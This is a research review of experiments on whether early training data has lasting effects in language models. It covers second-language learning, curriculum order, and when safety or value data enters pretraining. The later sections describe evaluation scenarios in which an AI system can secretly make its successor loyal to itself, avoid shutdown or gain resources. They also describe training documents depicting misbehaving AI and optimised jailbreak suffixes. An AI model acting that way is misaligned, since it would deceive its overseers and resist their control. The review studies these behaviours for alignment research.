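In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) say that nobody had run this comparison in a controlled way before. They trained from scratch GPT-2 models (137 million weights), which predict the next token, and RoBERTa models (125 million), which fill in hidden words. The first language was German or Finnish and the second was English, with 600 million tokens per language.

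One group of models trained on alternating batches of the first language and English throughout. Another trained on the first language for six epochs, then only on English for six. Both groups saw the same English text the same number of times.

Constantinescu and colleagues measured English ability by how well the model predicted new text, whether it gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, and how it scored on comprehension tasks after a little fine-tuning. The late learners did slightly better than the bilingual models, more clearly for RoBERTa than for GPT-2. When both groups trained for 48 epochs per language instead of six, they performed about equally, so a much longer first-language stage didn't make English harder to learn.

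Models trained only on English did better than both groups on all three measures. But they were trained on a second English dataset of the same size instead of the German or Finnish one. Because they got twice as much English data, their lead is weak evidence about the effect of timing.

The late learners also started English with a new optimiser, which usually means a new learning-rate schedule. If so, the experiment resembles the learning-rate restart that let Pawlak's blurred networks mostly recover. It would then show that a model can learn a language late when the late training is strong, but not that it could do so at the low learning rates used in post-training.

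Constantinescu and colleagues compared only two starting points for English, the first batch and the end of the first-language stage. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) varies the training step at which the second language is introduced, and describes the effect of that choice as unexplored.

When the order was reversed so that English came first, the models quickly lost almost all of their English once German or Finnish training began. Adults who emigrate seldom forget their first language to this extent. Even 48 epochs of training on a first language didn't protect it. Models kept all of their English only if they continued to see it mixed in with the new language. Learning something first is therefore not enough to ensure that a language model retains it.

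### Building a critical period in

To get a critical period, Constantinescu and colleagues had to add one. After the first-language stage they changed the loss to

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{second}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta), \qquad R(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

where $\theta^{*}$ are the weights at the end of that stage and $F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight $i$. (The formula for $R$ is the standard form of this penalty, which is known as elastic weight consolidation.) The penalty makes it expensive to move any weight that mattered for the first language. The larger $\lambda$ is, the less plastic the model.

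With the penalty, the models showed both human patterns together, keeping much of their first language and learning the second badly. At high values of $\lambda$, they kept the first language intact and learned hardly any of the second. Longer training didn't help, because performance in the second language levelled off at a point that depended on $\lambda$. In a recovery test, this failure to catch up is the sign of a critical period, and producing it in these models required a deliberate change to the training objective.

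Children have a short working memory that grows as they age, and one hypothesis is that this helps them learn grammar. To imitate this growth, Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, trained a small GPT-2 on 5 million words of speech to children and penalised attention to distant words. The penalty at epoch $t$ was $m_t = m_0 r^t$ with $r$ below 1, so it shrank as training went on.

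On a grammar test where guessing scores 50 per cent, the model with the fading penalty scored 62.2 per cent, compared with 56.5 for a model without a penalty and 56.8 for one with a fixed penalty. Accuracy on pronoun case rose from 70.8 to 95.2 per cent, but accuracy on ellipsis fell from 73.3 to 43.1, and subject-verb agreement stayed at chance in every version. Mita and colleagues take the result as indirect support for the working-memory hypothesis. But they changed how the model processes text, not the timing of the data, so the experiment can't show whether later data would have had less effect.

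### Speech models that lose a language

Speech is a better place than text to look for a critical period, because in people the sounds of a language come closer to having one than its grammar does. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) trained HuBERT, a network that learns from recordings without transcripts, on the speech of parents talking to small children in English, Japanese or French. They trained it on one language, stopping at one of ten points between 5,000 and 120,000 steps, and then on a second language for 120,000 steps. They tested whether it could match the two clips with the same sounds out of three, such as "dig", "dog" and another speaker's "dig".

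Language models that switched to a second language later were at least as accurate in it as those that switched earlier. None matched a model trained on the second language alone, and those that switched earliest were furthest behind, the reverse of what happens in people. Models that switched later also tended to lose more of their first language.

The way the second-language labels were made weakens the first result. HuBERT learns by predicting labels that an earlier version of the network assigns to the sound, and here the model trained on the first language produced the labels for the second. A model that had barely learned its first language therefore produced poor labels for its second. Models that started the second language later had better labels, which could explain some of their advantage and could even hide a small loss of plasticity.

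In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) draw a different conclusion from speech-to-text models with 109 million weights. They designed their experiments to mirror the experience of the Korean adoptees who relearned Korean consonants faster than other Dutch adults. In the main example, a model trained on German for 8,400 updates and then only on French.

The model lost its German quickly, and within 4,000 updates its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word had fallen to 25.9 per cent. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent when the audio was scrambled, so the model was getting almost nothing from the German sound. In French, it reached 80 per cent accuracy in 30 per cent fewer updates than a model that had started with French. When both had completed the same total number of updates, they scored 93.6 and 93.7 per cent, even though the model that started with German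 had seen less French.

Plantinga and colleagues then taught the models German again. The model with early German reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than the French-only model. It also needed 12.8 per cent fewer steps than a model that had started with English, so simply having learned another language first doesn't explain the advantage.

The traces of German were concentrated in the lowest four of the encoder's twelve layers, which process sound before it is sorted into speech sounds. Plantinga and colleagues found that swapping those layers between the two models shrank the relearning advantage more than swapping higher ones did. They propose that low-level features persist because all the higher layers depend on them, while later training can easily change the higher layers. They expect grammar to leave weaker traces than sound does, but didn't test this.

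The learning rate doesn't explain this, because it rose during the first 12,000 updates and then stayed constant, so early German wasn't learned with larger steps. More training on German didn't always leave a stronger trace either. On average the trace was strongest after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates of the first language and slightly weaker after 8,400, though one of the four language pairs showed the opposite pattern.

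Plantinga and colleagues call these "critical-period effects", and they show that early experience can leave a lasting trace without a biological clock. This report calls such a lasting trace persistence. We can't tell whether the German had to come early to leave a trace, because no model in the study was trained on the same amount of German later, for instance halfway through its French. The trace makes German quicker to relearn and does no measurable harm to French.

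### Code first, then English

Constantinescu and colleagues found no disadvantage in learning another language first, but Harwani and Zheng (2026) report a consistent one in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*. They trained models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights in two equal phases. In the first phase, each model saw either English or one other kind of data, which was code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second, every model trained on a mixture of three quarters English and one quarter of the other data. The learning rate was constant after a short warm-up. At all three sizes, the models that started on other data finished with a clearly higher loss on English than those that started on English.

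Harwani and Zheng call this primacy bias and define it as the gap that remains after unlimited further training:

$$\Delta_{\text{prim}} = \lim_{t\to\infty}\Big[\ell\big(\theta_{\text{other first}}(t)\big) - \ell\big(\theta_{\text{English first}}(t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on English and $t$ the number of training steps. A positive value would be good evidence of a critical period. But actual runs stop, and at that point the two kinds of model had seen very different amounts of English. For the largest model, the schedule works out like this:

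| Order | English updates, phase 1 | English updates, phase 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 43,000 | 32,250 | 75,250 |
| Other data first | 0 | 32,250 | 32,250 |
| Other data first, with "Exposure Therapy" | about 12,900 | about 35,475 | about 48,375 |

The English-first model had 2.3 times as much English training, so we would expect it to be better at English whether or not the early weeks of training had a special effect.

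Harwani and Zheng say that each phase was long enough for the models largely to converge, in which case the extra English would hardly matter and the objection would fail. But the billion-weight model trained on about 1.4 billion bytes of text in total, or 1.4 bytes per weight. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is 20 tokens per weight, and a token is usually several bytes long. With so little text, more English almost certainly still helps on ordinary web text, though perhaps less on the simple children's stories in their other English corpus.

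The experiment therefore doesn't show that early code or German impairs later English. To test that, Harwani and Zheng could have kept training the late starters until they had seen as much English as the others, or compared them with models that skipped the first phase. Constantinescu and colleagues matched the amount of English, and their late starters did no worse.

Exposure Therapy, the remedy in the last row, has the same problem. It replaces 30 per cent of all updates with English examples. The models that received it had a lower English loss than those that didn't, but they also had about 50 per cent more English updates. Their average loss over both kinds of data was lower too, but that could reflect a more even split between the two, since a model usually learns more from its first million examples of one kind of data than from its last million.

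The main evidence for the title's claim about large models comes from a separate experiment with small image networks. In the first phase, networks trained on real pictures of digits, clothes or Japanese characters with random labels. In the second, they trained on the correct labels, except that a quarter of the updates again used randomly labelled pictures. Among narrow networks, those that started on random labels ended up much less accurate than those that started on correct ones. This gap shrank almost to nothing as the networks got wider.

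The amount of training on correct labels was also uneven here, at 120,000 updates against 90,000. But the imbalance is much smaller, and these networks trained until their accuracy settled, so the finding is more believable. Harwani and Zheng suggest that wide networks could use different units for the correct labels, because the units most active on the random labels overlapped less with those most active on the correct ones. The overlap and the harm mostly declined together, although the overlap among the very most active units rose again in the largest networks.

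In the language models, the English gap didn't disappear with size. Harwani and Zheng had increased the training data along with the model, as developers do, so a bigger model would have no more spare capacity than a smaller one. The robustness of large language models to early data would then depend on how much data they have to fit as well as on their size. The gap itself is hard to use as evidence for this because the English was unmatched.

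### The same text in a different order

Giving every model the same text and changing only the order is a cleaner way to match their exposure. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, cut a large corpus into pieces of 2,048 tokens and trained models of 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens of it. One version of each model was trained on the pieces in random order. The others were trained on them sorted by how early in life people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are.

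In small models, the order of the training data affected accuracy, sometimes for the worse. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one kind of question grammar by about 9 percentage points on average, with the largest gains in models below 70 million weights and no gain at 410 million. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" and "at most" by about 14 points. Below about 160 million weights, models trained in random order also tended to deteriorate late in training, while those trained on sorted data deteriorated less. This difference was barely visible at 60 billion tokens, and many curriculum experiments stop before that point.

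In models with 410 million weights, most of these differences had narrowed. Elgaar and Amiri also trained models with a billion weights on data in random order and on data sorted by verb variety, and the differences were small there too. A control run with the data in reverse order lost much of the accuracy gain, so the direction of sorting matters in small models.

But it's hard to say what the order changed. Sorting by word frequency also moved computer code and programming forums to the front and a lot of general web text to the back. Any fixed order also determines what the model reads last, so a model could do better because of its final billion tokens. That would be a recency effect and not evidence of an early window.

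Elgaar and Amiri fitted a statistical model to the training runs of the smallest networks. They found that the networks passed through the same sequence of stages whatever the training order, but spent different amounts of time in each.

### One per cent of abstract data

The strongest evidence for an early window in a language model comes from an experiment that began training with non-linguistic data. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained a model of 135 million weights to track the contents of a stack, a pile from which only the top item can be removed. The model reads a series of instructions, such as add A, add B, remove, add C, and lists what is left, here A and C. This exercise took up about 1 per cent of the pretraining tokens. The model then trained on 2.69 billion tokens of ordinary educational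 web text.

After that, they fine-tuned the model on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as where the director of a film was born. The F1 score measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Pretraining (135 million weights) | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 38.1 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
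| Stack exercise, then web text | 42.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| Web text, then stack exercise (best learning rate) | 37.9 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| Web text, then stack exercise (original learning rate) | 23.6 | 25.1 | 45.0 |

The exercise added 3.9 points on the hardest benchmark when it came first and nothing when it came last. Shinnick and colleagues also inserted it after 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the web text, pausing the web text's learning-rate schedule while it ran, and the gains were smaller than at the start. When they fine-tuned copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining, those that had started on the stack did better every time, so the advantage lasted through billions of tokens of ordinary text.

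The gain appeared on questions where each step depends on the one before, but not consistently on questions that combine or compare separate facts. Models with the warm-up were no better at predicting web text. Models given a nearly identical exercise with a queue, where the oldest item leaves first, did worse on the questions than models given no exercise. Random weights with the same average size and spread as the stack-trained ones didn't reproduce the benefit, so the exercise does more than set the weights to a convenient scale.

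The comparison shows a real early advantage. It uses the same amount of the exercise at different points in training, and the scores at 135 million weights are averages over three pretraining runs, each fine-tuned three times. The evidence that later training can't make up the difference is weaker, because when the exercise came last it was either destructive or too weak to do much. At the original learning rate, it erased much of what the model knew about language, and the MuSiQue score fell by 14.5 points. At a tenth of that rate, scores barely changed. A fairer test would be to mix a larger amount of the exercise into ordinary text near the end of pretraining, as developers do in midtraining, to see whether the gap closes.

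A smaller experiment does suggest that the gap can persist. Shinnick and colleagues fine-tuned networks of about 13 million weights to follow chains of up to four links among ten items. After 100,000 updates, networks trained first on the stack exercise got nearly all the chains right, while those pretrained only on text still failed on four-link chains. When the stack exercise came after the text, accuracy on four-link chains was lower than with text alone.

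The experiments were small. The timing tests used the smaller of two models. The larger, with 360 million weights, had only one pretraining run and gained nothing on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Shinnick and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar warm-ups helped a model of 1.3 billion weights, but that work didn't compare early with late exposure.

The stack exercise seems to give a model a way of keeping track of things that later learning can build on. Plantinga and colleagues explain the traces of German they found the same way, saying the traces survived in the layers that everything else depends on. The result would support instilling values first only if later text builds on a value and doesn't replace it.

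### Too much pretraining

Most experiments so far have introduced the late data during pretraining. The argument for starting early also depends on whether long pretraining makes it harder for a model to learn from post-training.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) appears to show that more pretraining can leave a language model worse after fine-tuning. The researchers took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was then up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on school science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token copy performed at the level of a copy with half as much pretraining, even though it had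 been the best of the copies before fine-tuning.

The copies came from a single training run with a falling learning rate, so they also differed in the rate at which their pretraining had stopped. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens each, always lowering the learning rate to zero by the end. Then they disturbed the weights with random noise:

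$$\tilde\theta = \theta + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \gamma^2 \Sigma)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the size of the disturbance and $\Sigma$ is the spread of the weights before training. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same trend.

The heavily pretrained model is therefore fragile rather than rigid. A network past its critical period should barely respond to new data, but this one responds too much, and it loses more of what it had learned with each update. This fits the earlier finding by Kwok and colleagues that long pretraining made some language models less stable under fine-tuning.

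Fragility could still make late value training harder. The obvious way to limit the damage is to take smaller training steps, but Springer and colleagues note that this also limits what the model can learn. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines the learning rate's role. A developer could instead stop pretraining sooner. Putting the values into the first tokens wouldn't obviously help, since the values would then have to survive post-training in the same fragile weights.

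Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, whereas the decline in the small model began at about 2,500. The smaller version of Olmo 3, trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, received about 850 per weight. If tokens per weight determines when the decline begins, which nobody has established, the Olmo 3 model is still well below that point.

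### How far the results reach

The largest models in experiments that vary when data arrives have about a billion weights, and the only clear advantage from early data comes from a model with 135 million. When researchers compared model sizes and held the data fixed, order mattered less in bigger models. The Harwani and Zheng language models are the exception, but there the larger models were trained on more data and the amounts of English didn't match.

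| System | Scale | Matched dose? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text models, German or Finnish then English (Constantinescu and colleagues) | 125 and 137 million weights | Yes | Late English no worse; a critical period only with an added penalty |
| Small GPT-2 with growing memory (Mita and colleagues) | 5 million words | Same data; timing not varied | Better grammar overall (62.2 against 56.5 per cent), worse on some items |
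| Speech network, ten switching points (Koga and colleagues) | 82 to 107 hours of speech per language | Yes, for the second language | Later start no worse; the first language fades |
| Speech-to-text models that change language (Plantinga and colleagues) | 109 million weights | No late-German comparison | German lost, then relearned in 14.3 per cent fewer steps |
| Language models, other data then English (Harwani and Zheng) | 100 million to 1 billion weights | No: English-first had 2.3 times as much English | Higher English loss, which the dose could explain |
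| Image networks, random labels first (Harwani and Zheng) | Small networks of varying width | No: 4 to 3 | Harm nearly disappears in wide networks |
| Language models, same text reordered (Elgaar and Amiri) | 14 million to 1 billion weights | Yes | Effects in small models, mostly gone by 410 million |
| Stack exercise at different points (Shinnick and colleagues) | 135 million weights | Yes | Up to 3.9 points gained at the start, none at the end |
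| Fine-tuning after longer pretraining (Springer and colleagues) | 1 and 7 billion weights | Not a timing test | More fragile at 1 billion weights; not seen at 7 billion |

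## Experiments that change when safety and value data enter training

No experiment on honesty or harmlessness has controlled the amount of data as carefully as the one in which models learned German first and English later. Since 2023, though, several groups have added safety data, or descriptions of how an AI system should behave, at different points in training and measured how the models behaved. In the first of these experiments, adding the data from the start of training seemed to work best.

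### Feedback from the start or only at the end

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens. They wanted the models to avoid offensive text, personal details such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's usual style rules. The "human preferences" of the title came from automatic classifiers and checkers, which scored every sentence or line of the training text for these faults.

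Of the five methods they tried, conditional training worked best overall. The training program puts a marker in front of each sentence, one kind for good sentences and another for bad ones, and the model learns to predict the markers and the sentences together. It maximises

$$\log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots)$$

where $x^i$ is the $i$-th sentence, $c^i$ is its marker and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns. In use, the developer supplies the "good" marker and lets the model continue from there. The model still learns what an insult looks like, but it writes the kind of sentence that used to follow the good marker. The average toxicity score of its text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

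To test whether the feedback had to come early, Korbak and colleagues trained models normally on the first 50 or 90 per cent of the tokens and used feedback only for the rest. Models with feedback from the start did better on all three tasks. Weak late updates probably don't explain the difference, because the researchers restarted the learning-rate schedule and searched separately for the best learning rate and batch size. On personal details, the models with feedback from the start scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for feedback in the last half and 0.0023 for feedback in the last tenth. When another language model wrote prompts designed to make the models leak, those with feedback from the start took ten rounds to reach the level that a late-trained model reached after one.

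But the models that got feedback from the start received twice as much of it as those that got it only for the last half of training, and about ten times as much as those that got it only for the last tenth. The amount alone could explain the ranking, because the scores of conditionally trained models were still falling when training ended. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a model's alignment is "closely tied to the quantity of human feedback it receives". They didn't train a group with feedback only in the first half, which would have allowed a comparison of equal amounts given early and late.

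Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, showed that changing the data late can shift a tendency that a model has been acquiring for most of its training. Pythia is a set of language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. The developers saved many copies during training, so researchers can resume from a saved copy with altered text. Biderman and colleagues did this for the last 7 or 21 per cent of training, about 21 or 63 billion tokens, and changed most masculine pronouns to feminine ones. This reduced gender bias on a benchmark designed to measure it. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports the same result for a newer family of models, with the pronouns swapped at intermediate stages of pretraining and only in documents that mention stereotyped professions.

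Neither study swapped pronouns at the very start of training, so we can't tell whether an early swap would have had a larger effect. Biderman and colleagues did test position on a simpler outcome, and found that a passage's place in the training order made no difference to whether the model memorised it.

### Toxic text that makes correction easier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that toxic text early in training can make later correction easier rather than harder. They trained models with about a billion weights on some 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the data, depending on the model. The researchers then tried several methods of making each model less toxic.

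One method was simply a prompt that asks for respectful text. Another was steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text and pushes the activity away from it while the model writes. They also used supervised fine-tuning and preference training. These are the toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on a set of prompts about demographic groups:

| Correction | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
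|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model before any correction, but less toxic after every correction. Strong steering damaged its ability to predict ordinary text quite badly. Weak steering hardly affected that ability, and still made the model less toxic than the clean model was after strong steering.

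Li, Chen and colleagues explain this by the way networks store concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the concepts share directions. If the unit vector $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert$$

When a concept is rare in the training data, it is highly entangled with other concepts, so pushing the model away from it disturbs unrelated concepts too. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, adding more data about a rare feature sharply reduced its entanglement. A model that has read a lot of abusive text may likewise represent abuse more separately from other concepts, which makes the abuse easier to remove.

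Adding more 4chan posts did not always reduce toxicity. After preference training, the toxicity score was 38.9 with no 4chan posts, 26.9 with 15 per cent and 29.3 with 20 per cent. With steering, the best proportion was around 10 per cent.

These experiments varied the amount of toxic text but not when it appeared in pretraining, so they can't show whether toxic text matters more early than late. However, preference training worked better on the 4chan models, which is evidence against a simple form of the worry about bad early data, that exposure in pretraining makes toxic behaviour permanent.

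### Safety data after 0, 20, 60 or 100 per cent of pretraining

Sam and colleagues varied the point in training at which they began adding safety data. Their models had 1.7 billion weights and trained on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. They used up to three kinds of safety data. The first was harmful web pages that another language model had rewritten to explain why the content is dangerous. The second was short conversations, made from the most harmful pages, in which an assistant declines a harmful request. The third, used only in some versions, was harmful documents with a special tag inserted at random places, so that the model learned to expect the tag wherever the text was harmful.

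Until that point, each model trained only on text that had passed a safety filter. In the condition called 100 per cent, pretraining used filtered text throughout, without the safety data. After pretraining, all the models received the same instruction tuning, which included some safety examples, and then trained for one pass on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Sam and colleagues had the models write in two ways. In ordinary decoding, the model picks each token at random from the ten it considers most likely. In SafeBeam, it keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly discards the half in which it expects the harm tag most strongly. The best starting point depended on the method and the test:

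| Test | Safest starting point |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, straight after pretraining, ordinary decoding | 20 or 60% |
| Harmful prompts, after instruction tuning, ordinary decoding | 20 or 60% |
| Harmful prompts, after mathematics, ordinary decoding | about 20% |
| The same three tests with SafeBeam | 0% |
| Prompts with an optimised attack suffix, ordinary decoding | little difference |
| Prompts with an optimised attack suffix, SafeBeam | 20 or 60% |
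| Internal separation of safe from unsafe text | 0% |

The attack suffix is a string of tokens that an algorithm adjusts over 500 steps until the model is likely to begin its answer with "Sure". To measure how well the model internally separates safe from unsafe text, Sam and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the activity of its last layer on 500 safe and 500 unsafe documents. The earlier the safety data started, the better the classifier did on new documents, especially when the safety data included harm tags.

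The benefit of starting in the middle was clearest after the mathematics training, the most important test of whether safety lasts. Immediately after pretraining, the model trained only on filtered text was the least safe under ordinary decoding. This fits the finding about 4chan posts, since a model trained on no harmful material has had little chance to learn how to handle it.

Introducing safety data early also did not reduce general ability. The average score on seven standard benchmarks was 37.2 per cent when safety data entered at the start of training, 36.7 when it entered at 20 per cent, 35.6 at 60 per cent and 36.1 with no safety data. On a trivia test, the model given safety data from the start scored 12.7 per cent, and the one given it from 60 per cent scored 5.8. Models given safety data early were also slightly more likely to answer harmless requests under ordinary decoding.

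An earlier start also meant more safety data. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that timing must matter too, because safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of data. This would follow if more safety data always helped. But Li, Chen and colleagues found that an intermediate dose worked best in the range they tested, and if the same is true of safety data, the amount alone could produce the pattern Sam and colleagues found.

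The advantage of an early start under SafeBeam may also be a matter of dose. SafeBeam depends on how reliably the model predicts the harm tag. Sam and colleagues suggest that an early start helps because the model practises the association between harmful text and the tag throughout pretraining. Because this explanation rests on repetition, it would apply equally to a model that started late but saw more tagged documents per billion tokens.

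It's also hard to tell how large the differences are compared with chance. The captions attribute the graphs' bands to five seeds or five training runs, but the appendix describes averaging over five sampled answers, and five seeds for the linear classifier. Since one pretraining run took 32 high-end processors six to seven days, the bands probably show how much one model's answers vary, not how much two models trained with the same recipe would differ.

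Still, the results suggest that if there is a critical period for learning to refuse harmful requests, it had not closed by 360 billion tokens. Models that began safety training at that point, with 40 per cent as much safety data, were among the safest under ordinary decoding. Every model spent its early phase on filtered text or on text with safety data, and none began on ordinary web pages and switched to safety data later. So Sam and colleagues did not test whether the effects of bad early data are hard to undo, which is what worries people who want to instil values from the first token.

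### Documents about well-behaved AI systems

Tice and colleagues started from ordinary web text. They suspected that language models learn how an AI system behaves partly from what people write about AI, much of which describes machines that deceive or rebel. To test this, they pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and midtrained them on another 50 billion, varying only the material about AI.

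They measured behaviour with 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The misaligned action always has some practical benefit, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. A language model wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, podcasts and similar sources on AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook.

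For each article question, Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI system in a similar situation does the right thing, and about as many in which it does the wrong thing. The documents were written as news reports, research papers, textbook chapters, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film summaries. They generated none for the textbook questions, so those questions test whether the effect extends to situations the documents don't cover.

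The ordinary model chose the misaligned action on 45 per cent of the article questions. Adding documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1 per cent of all tokens, cut this to 9 per cent. On the textbook questions, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent, so the models had not just memorised answers. Filtering out most of the text about AI helped much less, with rates of 31 per cent on the article questions and 22 per cent on the textbook questions.

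When Tice and colleagues added only long fictional stories about kind and reliable AI characters, the effect was much weaker, even though one collection of stories contained more tokens than the main set of midtraining documents. They suggest that most of the words in a story describe plot and scenery, and that the main documents resemble the test questions more closely. That resemblance is a reason for caution about the 9 per cent figure, which was measured with the same questions the main documents were written around.

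#### Throughout, in midtraining or at the very end

Tice and colleagues compared three schedules for adding the documents. One group of models got them throughout, with about 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 0.5 billion in midtraining, the last 9 per cent of the run. A second group got only the 0.5 billion tokens in midtraining. A third got 0.5 billion tokens after midtraining, in an extra stage that also repeated some midtraining text. That stage totalled 1 billion tokens, or about 240 updates at their batch size.

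They then put every model through post-training. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the article questions before and after.

| Documents added | Before post-training | After, told "You are an AI assistant" | After, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Well-behaved AI, midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% | 13.8% |
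| Well-behaved AI, very end only | 0.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| Misbehaving AI, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Misbehaving AI, midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 42.3% |
| Misbehaving AI, very end only | 73.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |

Before post-training, the later the documents came, the more they changed the model's behaviour, even though the dose was ten times smaller. A model given the documents in its last 240 or so updates almost never chose the misaligned action.

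Post-training then reduced the gains from adding the documents late. With the plain assistant prompt, the misalignment rate rose by only 3 points in the model that had seen the documents throughout, but by about 14 points in the midtraining-only and end-only models. Tice and colleagues think the rates rose because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and rarely covered deception or power-seeking.

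After post-training, documents throughout and documents at the very end led to nearly the same rates. Documents in midtraining alone gave about 80 per cent of the benefit when the system prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and about half with no system prompt. Tice and colleagues say that late documents capture most of the benefit. This was true of documents at the very end under every prompt they tried, and of documents in midtraining under most prompts.

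The smaller rise after post-training in the models that had seen the documents throughout is this study's closest evidence for an early advantage. These models got the same midtraining documents as the midtraining-only group, plus 5 billion tokens before that. The comparison therefore shows the effect of adding earlier documents, at eleven times the total dose. It doesn't show how 0.5 billion tokens in the first tenth of pretraining would compare with the same amount in the last tenth. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model per condition, so we can't tell whether another run with the same recipe would rank the conditions in the same order. Their error bars come from eight ways of wording each question.

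The late documents also had the advantage of a high learning rate. Midtraining raised the rate to three quarters of the pretraining peak, about 19 times the rate at which pretraining had ended, and the extra stage at the end used the same peak. In the image-recognition experiments, a similar increase let damaged networks recover. The results therefore show that a model can learn how an AI system should behave late in training if that training is strong, but they are weaker evidence about what post-training could do alone.

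Other developers' models provide some evidence on that question. OLMo 2, a 7-billion-weight predecessor of Olmo 3, was not trained on the synthetic documents. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 7.7 per cent of the time, a lower rate than any model in the table. Olmo 3 scored 13.3 per cent. The comparison is loose because these models had different post-training from those in the table, and their pretraining data was different and much larger. But it suggests that the synthetic documents aren't the only way to reach a low rate.

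Early documents also reduced the models' general ability slightly more than late ones did. The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49 per cent to 45 with documents throughout training, and to 47 with documents only in midtraining or at the very end. On an easy science test, the model with documents throughout lost 11 points and the models with late documents lost 2. Some of this may be chance, since the order of the other data changed too.

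#### Misbehaving AI, early and late

After post-training, the model that had read about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 41.0 per cent for the ordinary model. If bad early data locked in, this model should have been the hardest to correct. The models that read the same kind of documents only in midtraining or at the very end remained worse than the ordinary model, at around 47 per cent.

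The models given bad documents throughout and the midtraining-only group were trained on the same bad midtraining documents. They differed only in that the first group also saw 5 billion tokens about misbehaving AI during pretraining, yet its final misalignment rate was 20 points lower. The model's misalignment also dropped substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of bad documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues have no firm explanation for this drop.

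They suggest that the early bad documents worked like the 4chan posts, giving the model a clear idea of misaligned behaviour that post-training could then discourage. Each condition had only one run, so the effect needs repeating before anyone relies on it. So far, the evidence is the opposite of what a critical period for bad data would predict, because the later documents did the lasting harm.

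#### After more fine-tuning

Tice and colleagues also tested how well the good behaviour lasts by fine-tuning the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, with no safety content. The models kept roughly the misalignment rates they had after post-training. The researchers saw no alignment elasticity, a term others use for the tendency to drift back towards behaviour from the end of pretraining.

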